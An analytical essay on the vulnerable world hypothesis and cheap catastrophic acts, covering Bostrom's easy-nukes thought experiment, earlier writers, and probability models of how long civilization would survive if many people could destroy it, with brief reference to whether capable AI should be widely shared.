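# Cheap, publicly known ways to destroy the world: could civilization survive them, and how widely should capable AI be shared?

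## The easy-nukes thought experiment and the vulnerable world hypothesis

A low-cost catastrophic act is a deliberate act that needs little money, skill, time or help and that devastates civilization, either by itself or when a modest number of people do it. If everyone knew how to perform such an act, somebody would probably do it soon, because a few of the world's billions of people want mass destruction and little would stop them. Scientists and philosophers have discussed versions of this argument for decades, mostly about nuclear weapons and biotechnology. It also applies to artificial intelligence, because giving everyone capable AI tools may raise the number of people able to cause mass harm.

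The best-known version comes from *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2019 paper in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines an alternate history where anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery.

Bostrom's story starts from a real event. On 12 September 1933, the physicist Leo Szilard read in the newspaper that Ernest Rutherford, a founder of nuclear physics, had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction, the basis of both reactors and bombs. Physicists later established that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard and expensive to produce. Bostrom changes that one fact. In his version, a bomb needs only an electric current sent through a metal object between two sheets of glass, and Szilard realizes this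 at once.

Szilard first thinks of keeping the discovery secret, as he did in reality. But he cannot persuade many colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why, which spreads the secret. Meanwhile physics advances, and before long any inventive science student can work out the secret independently. So Szilard recruits Albert Einstein, and they write to President Roosevelt. Their letter in real life helped start the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb, but in the thought experiment the government tries to shut down research on the subject.

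A ban on nuclear physics would run into trouble immediately, because the government could not explain the reason for it without giving the secret away. If the ban got through Congress and the courts anyway, universities would close their physics departments, and the displaced students and professors would try to guess what the danger was. Some would guess right. A few of those would tell friends to show that they were in the know, and perhaps one who opposed the ban would publish the secret. Employees of the remaining government laboratories would let things slip, spies would carry the secret abroad, and foreign scientists would discover it for themselves.

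The other option is to remove the materials needed to build the bomb. Politicians would find the will to do this only after a few cities had been destroyed, and even then no civilization can give up metal. The authorities could ban glass and seize batteries and magnets, but glass fragments would remain in the landscape for years and some people would have hidden what they owned. Meanwhile, nihilists, extortionists, people with a grievance and the merely curious would destroy many more cities. Bostrom describes two ways this might end. In the one he calls optimistic, the survivors abandon the cities and live without electricity or glass, under informants, police raids and constant monitoring, and anyone who keeps the forbidden materials is executed on the spot. In the other, order collapses and factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody is left who can assemble a bomb. Even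 then, the knowledge survives or later physicists rediscover it.

Bostrom's easy-nukes story is not evidence that an easy method of mass destruction exists, and he says plainly that this particular one does not. The story also makes catastrophe easier by stipulating that every house contains the ingredients and that nobody has a defence against the explosion. Given those assumptions, the rest of the story requires only that secrecy fail once, somewhere. Bostrom supports his claim that it would fail quickly with plausible detail, but he does not demonstrate it.

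The story does show how much depended on a fact about materials that nobody chose. *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Michael Nielsen, 2023) illustrates this with a calculation. A one-kilotonne explosion releases a little over 4 trillion joules. At a wholesale price of about five cents per kilowatt-hour, that much electricity costs roughly $50,000. The United States' B83 thermonuclear bomb cost even less, about $8,000 per kilotonne in 2023 dollars, including research and testing. The Manhattan Project cost more than $20 billion in the same dollars, so the energy was not what made it expensive. Bombs stay out of private hands because fissile material is difficult to produce, not because of any general principle about energy.

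### The urn and the hypothesis

Bostrom generalizes from nuclear weapons by comparing human creativity to drawing balls from a giant urn, where each ball is an idea, discovery or invention. Most of the balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial), and the rest, including nuclear weapons, have been shades of grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity cannot put a ball back after drawing it, and it has not drawn a black one so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than wise technology policy.

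The urn image is slightly misleading, because a ball has its colour before anyone draws it, whereas the danger of an invention depends partly on the world that receives it. Nielsen notes that whether something can cause a pandemic depends on how well existing immune systems can respond to it, which is an accident of biological history, not a law of physics. Bostrom allows for this when he writes of vulnerabilities opening and closing. The easy-nukes world becomes vulnerable when somebody finds the method. It stops being vulnerable if people develop affordable protection, or if society declines so far that nobody can build the device.

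Stated loosely, the vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn holds at least one black ball. More exactly, it is that if "technological development continues", humanity will at some point attain capabilities that "make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless it first "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". In terms of conditional probability, there is some level of technology at which the chance of devastation is close to one, given that the world reaches that level and keeps roughly its present political order. This leaves open how likely devastation is if the order changes or development stops short, which is why Bostrom can add that the hypothesis does not imply doom.

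He calls that present order the semi-anarchic default condition and defines it by three features. First, states have a limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to commit a crime, even one that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes. Second, the world has a limited capacity for global governance. It has no dependable way to solve coordination problems between states, especially where vital security interests are at stake. Third, people's motives are diverse. Many people pursue money, power, status or comfort, and a few, whom he calls the apocalyptic residual, would act to destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

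The first and third features matter most in the easy-nukes story. Governance matters too, though less directly, since a country that polices its own territory perfectly gains little if its neighbour does not. How far a civilization would have to move from the default condition depends on the vulnerability it faces, and the word "sufficiently" in the hypothesis leaves that open. If a civilization survived a dangerous technology, a defender of the hypothesis could therefore always reply that it must have changed sufficiently. The claim has content only where somebody has specified in advance how much change a given danger requires.

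Bostrom defines "devastation" as any destructive event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than 50 per cent in world GDP that lasts for over a decade. With about eight billion people alive, 15 per cent means some 1.2 billion deaths. He also mentions a stricter variant, about human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential, but deliberately chooses a lower threshold. He wants to know when leaving the world as it is would have consequences bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic remedies, such as far more intrusive surveillance, and a catastrophe well short of extinction could be bad enough.

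### Easy destruction and the other vulnerabilities

The easy-nukes world is the model for what Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability: a technology so destructive and so easy to use that, under the default condition, the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. He works through several versions of the scenario to show how destructiveness and ease of use trade off against each other.

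A Type-1 vulnerability does not require that one person be able to destroy civilization. Even if hydrogen bombs were easy to make, one person would struggle to build hundreds of them and place them in hundreds of cities without being caught. But hundreds of people might each destroy one city. That would be roughly enough to meet Bostrom's threshold of 15 per cent of humanity killed. If each bomb killed two million people, six hundred bombs would reach it, not counting deaths from the famine and disorder that followed.

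Bostrom reaches those hundreds of people by a statistical argument. Any given person has some small chance of being moved to carry out such an attack by ideology, revenge, extortion, delusion or simple curiosity, so a large enough population will contain many people who would. The danger comes from the overlap between those people and the ones who have everything they need to do it (the empowered actors). For nuclear weapons, the empowered actors have so far been a handful of governments. In the thought experiment they include nearly everyone, even if no one has become more wicked. Bostrom adds that the first attack would make matters worse, because afterwards the possibility would be on everyone's mind.

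The three other types in his typology don't depend on an apocalyptic residual, because ordinary ambition, fear or convenience is enough to cause the devastation. In a Type-0 vulnerability, a technology carries a hidden risk and its inventors devastate civilization by accident, as might have happened if the first nuclear test had ignited the atmosphere. In Type-2a, powerful actors have strong incentives to use a devastating capability, for instance because whichever side strikes first in a nuclear war would survive. In Type-2b, a great many people each have reason to do something slightly harmful, and the harms add up, as they would under a much more severe version of global warming. Low-cost catastrophic acts belong to Type-1, the only type that depends on people with very unusual aims.

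Bostrom regards the truth of the vulnerable world hypothesis as "an open question", though he thinks the available evidence makes it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. The hypothesis is true if a vulnerability of any type lies ahead. Somebody could therefore agree with him because of the risk of arms races or accidents, and still think an easy, deliberate route to devastation is improbable, so the claim that such a route lies ahead needs separate evidence.

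Nielsen argues for keeping the question open by recalling Admiral William Leahy, the senior American military officer at the end of the Second World War, who declared, as an expert in explosives, that the atomic bomb would never go off. Leahy had taught physics and chemistry, and his knowledge was sound, but the bomb worked on principles that hardly anyone had suspected a few decades earlier. The anecdote is a good reason to distrust a confident no, but it doesn't justify a confident yes, and experts have also been wrong in the other direction. Nielsen also sets out a rival "Friendly World Hypothesis", on which humanity is extremely unlikely ever to attain capabilities that make its own end near-inevitable, even if policing and governance stay as weak as they are. He treats this and the vulnerable world hypothesis as ends of a range of positions.

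### Earlier versions of the idea

Nielsen writes that many authors had discussed the idea before 2019, but that "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", published that year, is the first in-depth analysis he knows of. The earlier writers agree that progress itself produces the danger, but they differ a good deal over who would cause the destruction.

In *Can we survive technology?* (1955), written for a *Fortune* series in which prominent Americans described the next 25 years, the mathematician John von Neumann argued that the industrial revolution had always relieved its tensions by spreading over more territory and was now running out of room on Earth. He thought no particular invention was to blame, because the techniques that create the danger are themselves useful or closely related to useful ones. He therefore expected bans to fail. It is "never possible to separate the lions from the lambs",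 he wrote, and official secrecy lasts perhaps half a decade. He thought only a worldwide authority could enforce a ban, and that states able to create one that strong would already have solved their problem. He concluded that "for progress there is no cure" and put his trust in day-to-day judgment.

Von Neumann anticipated much of the easy-nukes story, including the failure of secrecy and of prohibition, but not the lone destroyer. He had in mind states that fight nuclear wars or meddle with one another's climate, which is closer to the first-strike case. His forecasts are also a reason for some caution about dates in this literature. He thought that energy might be free within a few decades, and that large-scale intervention in the climate would probably come in about the same time.

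*Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), a *Wired* essay by Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the danger from individuals into the discussion. Joy wrote that nuclear weapons had needed rare raw materials and closely guarded information, and that biological and chemical weapons had tended to need large-scale programmes. In his view, genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would need neither rare materials nor large facilities, so knowledge alone would be enough. He called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" and thought self-replication would amplify it, because organisms and tiny machines, unlike bombs, can copy themselves. He was thinking partly of Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who had killed three people in a 17-year campaign and badly injured a friend of Joy's. Joy remarked that it was lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician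 and not a molecular biologist.

That remark contains most of the later Type-1 argument, since it describes a man in or near the apocalyptic residual whose means fell far short of what he wanted to do. Joy was less reliable on timing. He thought a breakthrough to molecular assemblers, machines that would build almost anything atom by atom, was quite likely within twenty years, but those years have passed without one. The British astronomer Martin Rees wrote a book on the theme, *Our Final Hour* (2003), whose subtitle includes terror and error alongside environmental disaster.

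The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky expressed a similar worry in a joke about Moore's law, the regular growth in the number of transistors on a chip. Futurist Speaker's *Is Moore’s Law for Mad Science Inevitable?* quotes him as saying that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every eighteen months. Nobody has measured such a rate, but if it were accurate, the number of people able to destroy the world would grow quickly. IQ scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, so about one person in 740 scores above 145 and about one in 44 above 130. A fall from the higher threshold to the lower would take 22 and a half years and would multiply the number of qualified people by about seventeen. The danger would then grow in small steps, each adding more people than the last, whereas the urn suggests a single unlucky draw.

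By October 2015, commenters on the blog Schneier on Security (2015) were discussing the figure, and one objected that intelligence was the wrong thing to measure. He wrote that he could probably find enough information online to design a nuclear bomb without understanding the physics well, but that he could not get the material. The easy-nukes thought experiment removes that obstacle by assuming that a bomb can be made from glass, metal and a battery, which everyone can find.

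## What counts as a cheap, publicly known catastrophic act

In the simplest version of the argument, every person on Earth has a button that kills everyone, and the question is how long the world would last. *A thought experiment on liberty and the survival of our species*, a short blog post, assumes that knowledge of nature will keep growing, that people will get better at sharing information, and that if everyone had such a button, "a few thousand people will rush to press" it. It concludes that humanity's self-destruction seems inevitable, because growing knowledge will one day reveal a way to kill everyone, everyone will soon hear of it, and individuals will be able to use it.

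That last step is not among the three premises, and it is the hardest to establish. People can know how something works and still lack the materials, the equipment or the practised hand to do it. The button hides the gap, because pressing it takes no skill or time and cannot fail. A fuller statement of the argument needs five premises:

1. There is an act that devastates civilization, either when one person performs it or when a modest number of people do.
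2. Very many people can perform it.
3. They know that they can.
4. At least a few of them would choose to.
5. Nothing reliably stops those few.

Therefore, devastation comes soon. How soon depends on how many people try each year and how often they succeed. If premise 4 means only that a few people would choose the act at some point in their lives, it follows only that devastation comes eventually.

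The button thought experiment assumes every premise except the fourth, which it makes easy to accept. One press is enough, so the world would still end even if the guess of a few thousand were a thousand times too high. The post gives no evidence for the number, only an invitation to agree. It also lists replies from friends and acquaintances. Some thought secrets are necessary, which is a proposal to make premise 3 false. Others expected a police state, which would make premise 5 false.

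### Denying the premises

Unlike the other premises, premise 1 cannot be tested in the usual way, a point Nielsen makes about the vulnerable world hypothesis as a whole. Finding a cheap, publicly known catastrophic act would confirm it, but failed searches cannot refute it, because it also covers technologies that do not exist yet. The danger of a technology also depends on the world it arrives in, so denying premise 1 means claiming that people will never reach a state of technology in which some act is devastating and the defences against it are missing. Nielsen expected people to answer yes or no by instinct when asked whether such acts are possible. He also found a third group who would rather not consider the question, and who in effect deny the premise without giving an argument.

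The other four premises are empirical claims about a particular act at a particular date. To test premise 2, one would count the people who have what they need to carry out the act. *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017) starts from the observation that few people have so far been able to end technical civilization, and that biotechnology and similar fields may give thousands or millions of people that power. Even for nuclear weapons, which only nine states have, the number of people able to use them is uncertain. Bostrom cites a claim by Daniel Ellsberg, a former American war planner, that for part of the Cold War officers several ranks down the chain of command had the authority to launch, and that even more officers had the physical ability. Anyone who denies premise 2 has to name something scarce that the act requires and explain why it will stay scarce.

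Someone who denies premise 3 must believe that, for as long as the danger lasts, nobody in any country will discover the act, or that everyone who does will keep it secret. Someone who denies premise 4 must believe that too few of the people with the means to carry out the act would do so. This goes against Bostrom's statistical argument that a large enough population will contain people who would. Estimating how many requires evidence about real attackers.

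Anyone who denies premise 5 must believe that the authorities can intercept nearly everyone who tries. The threat of punishment is not enough. Bostrom argues that for a sufficiently destructive technology, deterrence would fail even if the police were certain to catch every perpetrator, because some people would accept the punishment. If protective technology makes the act harmless, premise 1 fails instead, and nobody has to be stopped.

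Nielsen calls such acts "recipes for ruin", which he defines as simple, easily executed, immensely destructive and nearly ungovernable. This definition combines premises 1, 2 and 5. Separating them lets two people find where they disagree, since one may doubt that the act exists and the other that many people could perform it.

### What makes an act cheap

Whether an act counts as cheap depends on the money, skill, time, helpers and materials it requires, how visible it is to others and how likely it is to fail. Money, skill and materials mostly determine who can begin. Money or time can partly make up for a lack of skill, since a rich group can hire experts and a patient person can learn. Scarce materials, such as the fissile material in a nuclear bomb, are harder to work around.

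An act that is difficult and expensive when it is discovered can also become easy and cheap within a decade. Bostrom expects that some dangerous technologies would at first be hard to use and need special equipment, and that several years might pass before an average person could master them. During those years, perhaps only trained biologists in one type of laboratory could use them.

Time, helpers and visibility affect whether someone who starts will finish. A long project gives neighbours and police more time to notice it and the person more time to reconsider. Needing helpers makes success less likely because each of them must also be willing, and any of them might inform. Bostrom remarks in a note that the hundreds of bombers in the easy-nukes scenario need not coordinate. This matters because a single plot with hundreds of members would be much easier to discover than hundreds of one-person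 plots. On visibility, he asks whether others can observe the preparations and whether they can tell them apart from behaviour that nobody wants to forbid. A shop camera might record someone buying glass and batteries, but observers couldn't tell that purchase from an ordinary one.

The chance of failure also belongs on the list, though Bostrom says little about it in his cases. If an act works one time in a hundred and a hundred people try it independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63 per cent. Much also depends on whether someone who fails can try again, which they can't do if they die in the attempt or attract the police.

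Bostrom tests his notion of a Type-1 vulnerability on three imaginary cases:

| Case | Effort for one act | Result of one act | Type-1 vulnerability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very easy nukes | Anyone at all, in one afternoon | A portable thermonuclear weapon | Yes |
| Moderately easy nukes | Five semi-skilled people, for a year | One bulky device of a few kilotonnes | Perhaps not |
| Moderately easy bio-doom | Five semi-skilled people, for a year | Billions of deaths | Yes |

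The two "moderately easy" cases take exactly the same effort, but one qualifies and the other may not because they differ in how many successes devastation requires. Bostrom's threshold is about 1.2 billion deaths. Even on the generous assumption that each small nuclear device killed 50,000 people, reaching the threshold by direct deaths would take 24,000 devices. That would require 120,000 people, no longer a modest number, to each work for a year without being discovered. Bostrom thinks the great majority of cities might escape in the nuclear case, though he expects a much greater threat from well-resourced groups such as al-Qaeda or Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995. In the biological case, a single group of that kind would be enough, and he thinks civilization would probably be destroyed within a few years.

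The trade-off between ease and destructiveness fits in one line. If *a* is the number of attempts, *p* the chance that an attempt succeeds and *d* the number of deaths from each success, the threshold is crossed when

*a* × *p* × *d* ≥ 1.2 billion.

Making an act easier raises *a*, *p* or both. An act with a small *d* can therefore devastate civilization if it is extremely easy, and one with a huge *d* can do so even if it takes some work.

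The formula treats thousands of small attacks as equal to one large attack with the same death toll, though in practice they would differ. After the first few small attacks, governments would start to search, confiscate and guard, as they do in the easy-nukes story once several cities have been destroyed. A single release that kills billions would leave no time for this. But the early attacks would also give other people the idea, which would push *a* back up. Which effect would be stronger probably depends on how quickly the authorities could remove the means of attack, and in the easy-nukes world they could not do it quickly at all.

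### What it means for people to know

A person may know that something can be done, know how to do it, or be able to do it. In the easy-nukes story, practically everyone owns the ingredients of a bomb before anyone suspects that they could be used to make one. The ban on physics then reveals that there is a secret, but not the method. That is enough for some of the expelled students to work it out, because once they know an answer exists, they know where to look and that the effort will be worthwhile.

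Nielsen gives a real example of how short the step from a hint to a design can be. The nuclear weapons designer Ted Taylor told the writer John McPhee that there was a very simple way to make a crude bomb, but refused to describe it. The physicist Peter Zimmerman read the interview and produced a design. Nielsen compares this to folk stories in which saying a demon's true name is enough to summon it. The comparison goes a little too far, since building a bomb also requires nuclear material, which states control. Even with the material, a person may lack tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and struggle to put in writing.

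Premise 3 requires people who know how to perform the act and correctly believe that they have the means. A rumour that an easy method exists falls well short of this, though it can still do harm by prompting people to search for one.

Philosophers and game theorists also distinguish between mutual knowledge and common knowledge. A fact is mutual knowledge if everyone knows it, and common knowledge if everyone also knows that everyone knows it, and so on without limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a class in which each student has heard that the instructor will be late but may think that nobody else has. When one student says it aloud, the fact becomes common knowledge, even though no student learns anything new about the instructor.

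Such an announcement can change what people do, even if they already know what it says. Suppose two diners at a picnic have sauce on their faces, and each can see the other's face but not their own. The cook announces that at least one person is messy, which both already knew, and rings a bell repeatedly until everyone messy has wiped their face. At the first ring neither moves, because each sees that the other is messy. Each then reasons that the other would have wiped their face at the first ring if they had seen only clean faces, so at the second ring both wipe their faces.

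People follow chains of "she knows that he knows" only partway. In *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026) propose that people use a short cut when they see that an event is plainly public, and assume everyone present knows that everyone knows. In one experiment, participants read stories in which two characters either witnessed an event such as a car crash together or learned of it separately. When the event was public, participants' average confidence that the characters knew about it was 87.7 per cent, and it was still 72.5 per cent for a belief with six layers of "she knows that he knows". Asked indirectly whether layers of any depth would be justified, participants agreed 63.3 per cent of the time for public events. They wrongly agreed 23.3 per cent of the time when one character had learned of the event without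 the other's knowledge. The paper links such errors to bank runs and panic buying. The experiments are about car crashes and spilled coffee, so they are evidence of how people judge whether an event is public, not of how anyone would behave with a weapon.

An act doesn't have to be common knowledge for a lone attacker to carry it out, since he only has to know about it himself. Publicity has a more indirect effect. An act that everybody talks about becomes one of the things that a furious or despairing person thinks of doing, which Bostrom calls a "culturally salient affordance". A method that thousands of specialists have read about separately in a journal is widely known but may never occur to such a person.

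Publicity might also lead people who share a destructive aim but have never met to settle on the same notorious act. The economist Thomas Schelling described a man and his wife who lose each other in a department store. They meet again without having agreed on a place, because each goes where both would expect the other to go. This kind of convergence would matter most where devastation takes hundreds of separate attacks, and where someone might think his own attack pointless unless others followed. Schelling's example supports only the general mechanism, and its application to attackers is conjecture.

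### Acting first out of fear

People who have no wish to destroy anything may also attack because they expect others to. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether this fear could reinforce itself, with each side more likely to attack because it fears that the other will attack out of fear. He illustrates this in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980 edition) with an armed householder who meets an armed burglar. Both may prefer that nobody shoots, but each may still shoot in case the other does.

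In Schelling's model, each side gets 1 if neither attacks, 0 if both attack at once, *h* if it alone attacks by surprise, and −*h* if it alone is attacked, where *h* is between 0 and 1. Each side also has a known probability of attacking when it should not, through madness or a mistake. Suppose the other side intends to hold back, but has probability *P* of attacking anyway. Leaving one's own mistakes aside, attacking is then worth (1 − *P*)*h* on average and holding back is worth (1 − *P*) − *Ph*, so holding back is better as long as *P* is below 1 − *h*. If *h* is 0.5, both sides hold back when each has a probability of 0.2, and both attack when each has a probability of 0.8.

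So fear does not build gradually among players who calculate and know the odds. If the basic danger is enough to make at least one side attack, both do. If it isn't, each side's fear of the other's fear adds nothing. Schelling gets a gradual spiral only by changing the assumptions. In one version, the householder's nervousness frightens the burglar, whose fright makes the householder more nervous. In another, each side relies on an imperfect warning system and responds to danger by demanding less evidence before it strikes back, which makes a false alarm more likely.

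None of this gives anyone a reason to press a button that ends the world, because whoever presses it dies with everyone else and gains nothing by being first. Striking first makes sense only when the attack wouldn't kill everyone and there is a known rival to attack. A person among millions of anonymous button-holders has no such rival. Striking first out of fear is more plausible between states, or between armed factions like those in Bostrom's pessimistic ending, who would be attacking to survive.

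### Deliberate acts, accidents and profit

Accidents differ from cheap catastrophic acts in that nobody has to intend the destruction. In 1954, American scientists tested a thermonuclear bomb that they expected to yield 6 megatonnes, but it yielded 15 because they had misjudged one of the ingredients. Fallout poisoned the inhabitants of islands downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. If the scientists had made an equally large mistake about whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, they could have ended human history by accident.

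Accidents and deliberate acts need different remedies. Checks and safety catches work against accidents because the people involved want to avoid them, but someone who wants the disaster will try to get round these safeguards. In a world full of buttons, a person could press one deliberately or by mistake, and better training would help only with the mistakes.

The harm people cause for profit depends on how many of them join in. Bostrom imagines an action that saves each person some fraction of their yearly income but devastates civilization if half the world's population takes it. He guesses that a saving of less than 1 per cent might be enough to tempt that many. These people want the money, not the damage, so a tax or a fine can deter them. An extortionist also wants money, but his act counts as deliberate if he is prepared to carry out the threat.

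The world is safe from harm for profit if nearly everyone abstains. If only one driver in a million drove, cars would hardly affect the climate. But a single press of the button ends the world, even if nearly everyone abstains. If one person in a million would press it, that is 8,000 people out of eight billion.

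## How long the world would last: the arithmetic

How soon someone would use a cheap way to destroy the world depends on how many people could do it and how likely each of them is to do it in a given year. John Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, combines these two numbers in a simple model in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*. *E* is the number of actors able to end civilization, and *P* is the chance that a given actor does so in a given year. Sotos assumes that *P* is constant and the same for every actor, that the actors decide independently, and that one success is enough.

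The chance that a particular actor does not end civilization this year is 1 − *P*. Independent probabilities multiply, so the chance that none of the *E* actors does it in *y* years is

(1 − *P*)^(*E* × *y*).

Setting this equal to one half gives the median survival time, by which half of all civilizations in the same position would have ended. When *P* is small, the answer is very nearly

0.69 / (*E* × *P*) years,

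where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2.

Only the product of the two numbers matters. A thousand actors with a one-in-a-million chance each are as dangerous as a million actors with a one-in-a-billion chance. The average survival time is 1/(*E* × *P*), about 44 per cent longer than the median, because a few civilizations last a very long time. In this model, a civilization doesn't become safer by surviving, so after two centuries its median remaining survival time is the same as it was at the start.

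Sotos (2021), in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, applies the formula to molecular biologists who know how to make a civilization-ending plague, and assumes each has a one-in-a-million chance per year of doing so. With 3,000 such people, the median is 231 years, and with 30,000 it is 23 years. He uses the roughly 180,000 people who wrote five or more papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015 as a stand-in for the real number, which gives a median of about 3.8 years. The last two rows of the table apply the same formula to the world's entire population.

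| Empowered actors | Yearly chance for each | Median survival | Chance of lasting a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in a million | 231 years | 74% |
| 30,000 | 1 in a million | 23 years | 5% |
| 180,000 | 1 in a million | 3.8 years | 1 in 66 million |
| 8 billion | 1 in a billion | 32 days | practically none |
| 8 billion | 1 in a trillion | 87 years | 45% |

The figure of 180,000 is probably far too high. Someone can publish on genetic techniques for a whole career without knowing how to end civilization, and Sotos says only those who do know should count. As a rough check, if 180,000 people had each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of ending civilization since the end of 2015, it would have had about one chance in seven of lasting until October 2026. Sotos thinks one in a million is probably too low, but at one in 100,000, the chance of lasting that long would have been less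 than one in 200 million. So either far fewer people were able to end civilization, or they were much less inclined to than he supposes.

Sotos also considers the case where knowledge is not enough and an attacker has to hire experts and buy equipment. In 2021, 2,755 people and families had at least $1 billion, 228 had at least $10 billion and about two dozen had at least $50 billion. If each person or family who could afford an attack had a one-in-a-million chance per year of destroying the world, the median survival time would be 251 years if an attack cost $1 billion, about 3,000 years if it cost $10 billion and about 29,000 years if it cost $50 billion. A fall in the price from $50 billion to $1 billion would therefore shorten median survival more than a hundredfold, even if nobody's intentions changed.

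Each additional actor shortens the median by less than the one before. By Sotos's calculation, the 3,001st biologist shortens it by 28 days and the 30,001st by less than seven hours. He concludes that the first superintelligent machine might matter no more than one extra biologist, if it were no more likely to attack than a biologist. But each newcomer adds the same yearly risk, one in a million. The 30,001st shortens the median by only hours because the first 30,000 have already made it so short.

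### When everyone is able

If everyone has a button, *E* is the population of the world. Even if each person had only a one-in-a-billion chance of pressing it in a given year, eight billion people would press it eight times a year on average, and the median survival time would be about a month. For even odds of lasting a century, *P* has to be below about one in a trillion, and for a 99 per cent chance, below about one in 80 trillion.

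The yearly version treats everybody as equally likely to act. An alternative, closer to Bostrom's idea of an apocalyptic residual, is to assume that a fixed share *f* of people would act as soon as they could and that nobody else ever would. If each of *N* people has probability *f* of being in that group, the chance that the group is empty is (1 − *f*)^*N*, or about e^(−*f* × *N*). With eight billion people, *f* must be no more than about one in 11.5 billion for an even chance that nobody would act, and no more than about one in 800 billion for a 99 per cent chance.

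Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to a residual that no threat could deter. This is a guess, but it is so far above the safe level that even if it were a thousand times too high, someone would still almost certainly act. At one in a million, the chance that nobody would act has more than 3,400 zeros after the decimal point. At one in a billion, it is about one in 3,000. Arresting everyone in the residual would give only temporary relief, because about 130 million people are born each year, and at one in a million, about 130 of them would belong to it.

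*Bioterrorism and the Fermi Paradox* (Cooper, 2013) estimates a much longer time from assumptions that look just as grim. Cooper, a mathematician, was trying to explain the Fermi paradox, or why there is so little sign of intelligent life elsewhere. He argues that every species able to build spacecraft soon learns to redesign its own genetic chemistry, and that some individual then uses the technology to kill everyone. His model has ten billion people, each with a one-in-ten-million chance per year of releasing a pathogen that kills half the population. The mean time to extinction in the model is about 8,000 years.

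Civilization would end long before those 8,000 years were up. The inputs imply a thousand releases a year at the start, so the first comes after about nine hours on average and kills five billion people, more than three times Bostrom's threshold. Half of the potential attackers die as well, so the second release takes about another 18 hours, the third another 35, and so on. After ten halvings, which take about a year, some ten million people are left. If no children were born, 23 halvings would take about 8,400 years and leave some 1,200 people, which suggests that most of the 8,000 years is the time a small remnant takes to die out. Births would slow the decline. If the number of survivors grew by 2 per cent a year between attacks, the population would fluctuate around 300,000, with an attack about every 35 years.

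Cooper's numbers give a median of six hours until the first catastrophe when put into Sotos's formula. The two models differ little on the danger, since Sotos's measures the time until the first catastrophe and Cooper's measures the time until the last survivors die. The later part of Cooper's timetable is less believable than the earlier part, because a few hundred thousand people in the ruins would probably not have working laboratories.

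### Success, copycats and near misses

Sotos's *P* is the chance of ending civilization, so it combines the chance of trying with the chance of succeeding. If each of the 180,000 people has a one-in-a-million chance of trying in a given year, but only one attempt in a hundred works, the median survival time rises from under four years to almost four centuries. The thought experiment gives such short times because pressing the button always works. A real act that demands skill would often fail, at least at first.

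The risk depends heavily on whether people decide independently. If a thousand people each have a one-in-10,000 chance of attacking this year and decide separately, the chance that at least one attacks is 9.5 per cent. If they all belong to one sect and attack together or not at all, it is 0.01 per cent. When a single attack is enough to destroy the world, shared motives therefore lower the risk for a given average chance of attack per person, because more of the attacks are redundant.

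The opposite holds when devastation takes hundreds of attacks, as in the easy-nukes story. A wave of imitators could carry out as many attacks in a month as scattered individuals would in decades, leaving the authorities no time to respond between attacks. Imitation would also raise the average danger.

A constant *P* also assumes that nobody learns from failed attempts. Suppose one attempt in a hundred succeeds, and the first failure alarms governments into finding a way to stop all the others. The total risk is then 1 per cent, however many attackers there are, because the world ends only if the first attempt works. A much weaker response would still help. If each failure only halved the rate of further attempts, ten failures would cut that rate about a thousandfold. But attackers may also learn from earlier failures, and an act like the button gives no warning.

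Shovelain and Turchin (2018), in *The Probability of a Global Catastrophe*, object that Sotos holds the number of actors constant even though dangerous equipment keeps getting cheaper. They start with a single actor and let the number grow exponentially, giving each actor a one-in-100,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe. In their illustration, the cumulative probability of catastrophe rises from 1.4 per cent to 98.7 per cent over ten years, which they call the "dangerous decade".

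The paper is an unfinished draft, and its formula makes the rise too steep. It multiplies the latest number of actors by all the years that have passed, as if they had all been there from the beginning. It also doubles their number every 1.4 years instead of the two years given in the text. With both errors corrected, the rise from 1 per cent to 99 per cent takes nearly nine doublings, or about 18 years.

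That is still fast, but a mistake about *P* matters less when the number of actors is growing. With a fixed number of actors, overestimating *P* tenfold makes the survival time look ten times shorter than it is. If the number doubles every two years, the same mistake shifts the estimated date of catastrophe by less than seven years. The estimate then depends on whether the number of capable people grows that quickly. Shovelain and Turchin infer this growth mainly from the falling price of equipment, but the need for tacit knowledge could hold the number down even if equipment were nearly free, and AI tools could push it up.

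They also argue that smaller catastrophes would probably come first and might halt technological progress before anyone could cause a larger one. This would make the risk partly self-limiting, though the smaller catastrophes would still do terrible harm. But if the number of actors grew very quickly, many smaller attacks could come at once and together amount to a global catastrophe.

### Unequal actors and unknown odds

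Some biologists and billionaires are more dangerous than others. Sotos's original paper claims that variation in *P* between actors shortens survival, which is true for a known group with a given average. The chance that nobody acts this year is the product of each person's chance of not acting. By the inequality of arithmetic and geometric means, a product of numbers with a fixed average is largest when the numbers are equal, so any variation lowers it. If two people each have a 10 per cent chance of acting, the world has an 81 per cent chance of surviving the year. If one has a 20 per cent chance and the other has none, the world's chance is 80 per cent.

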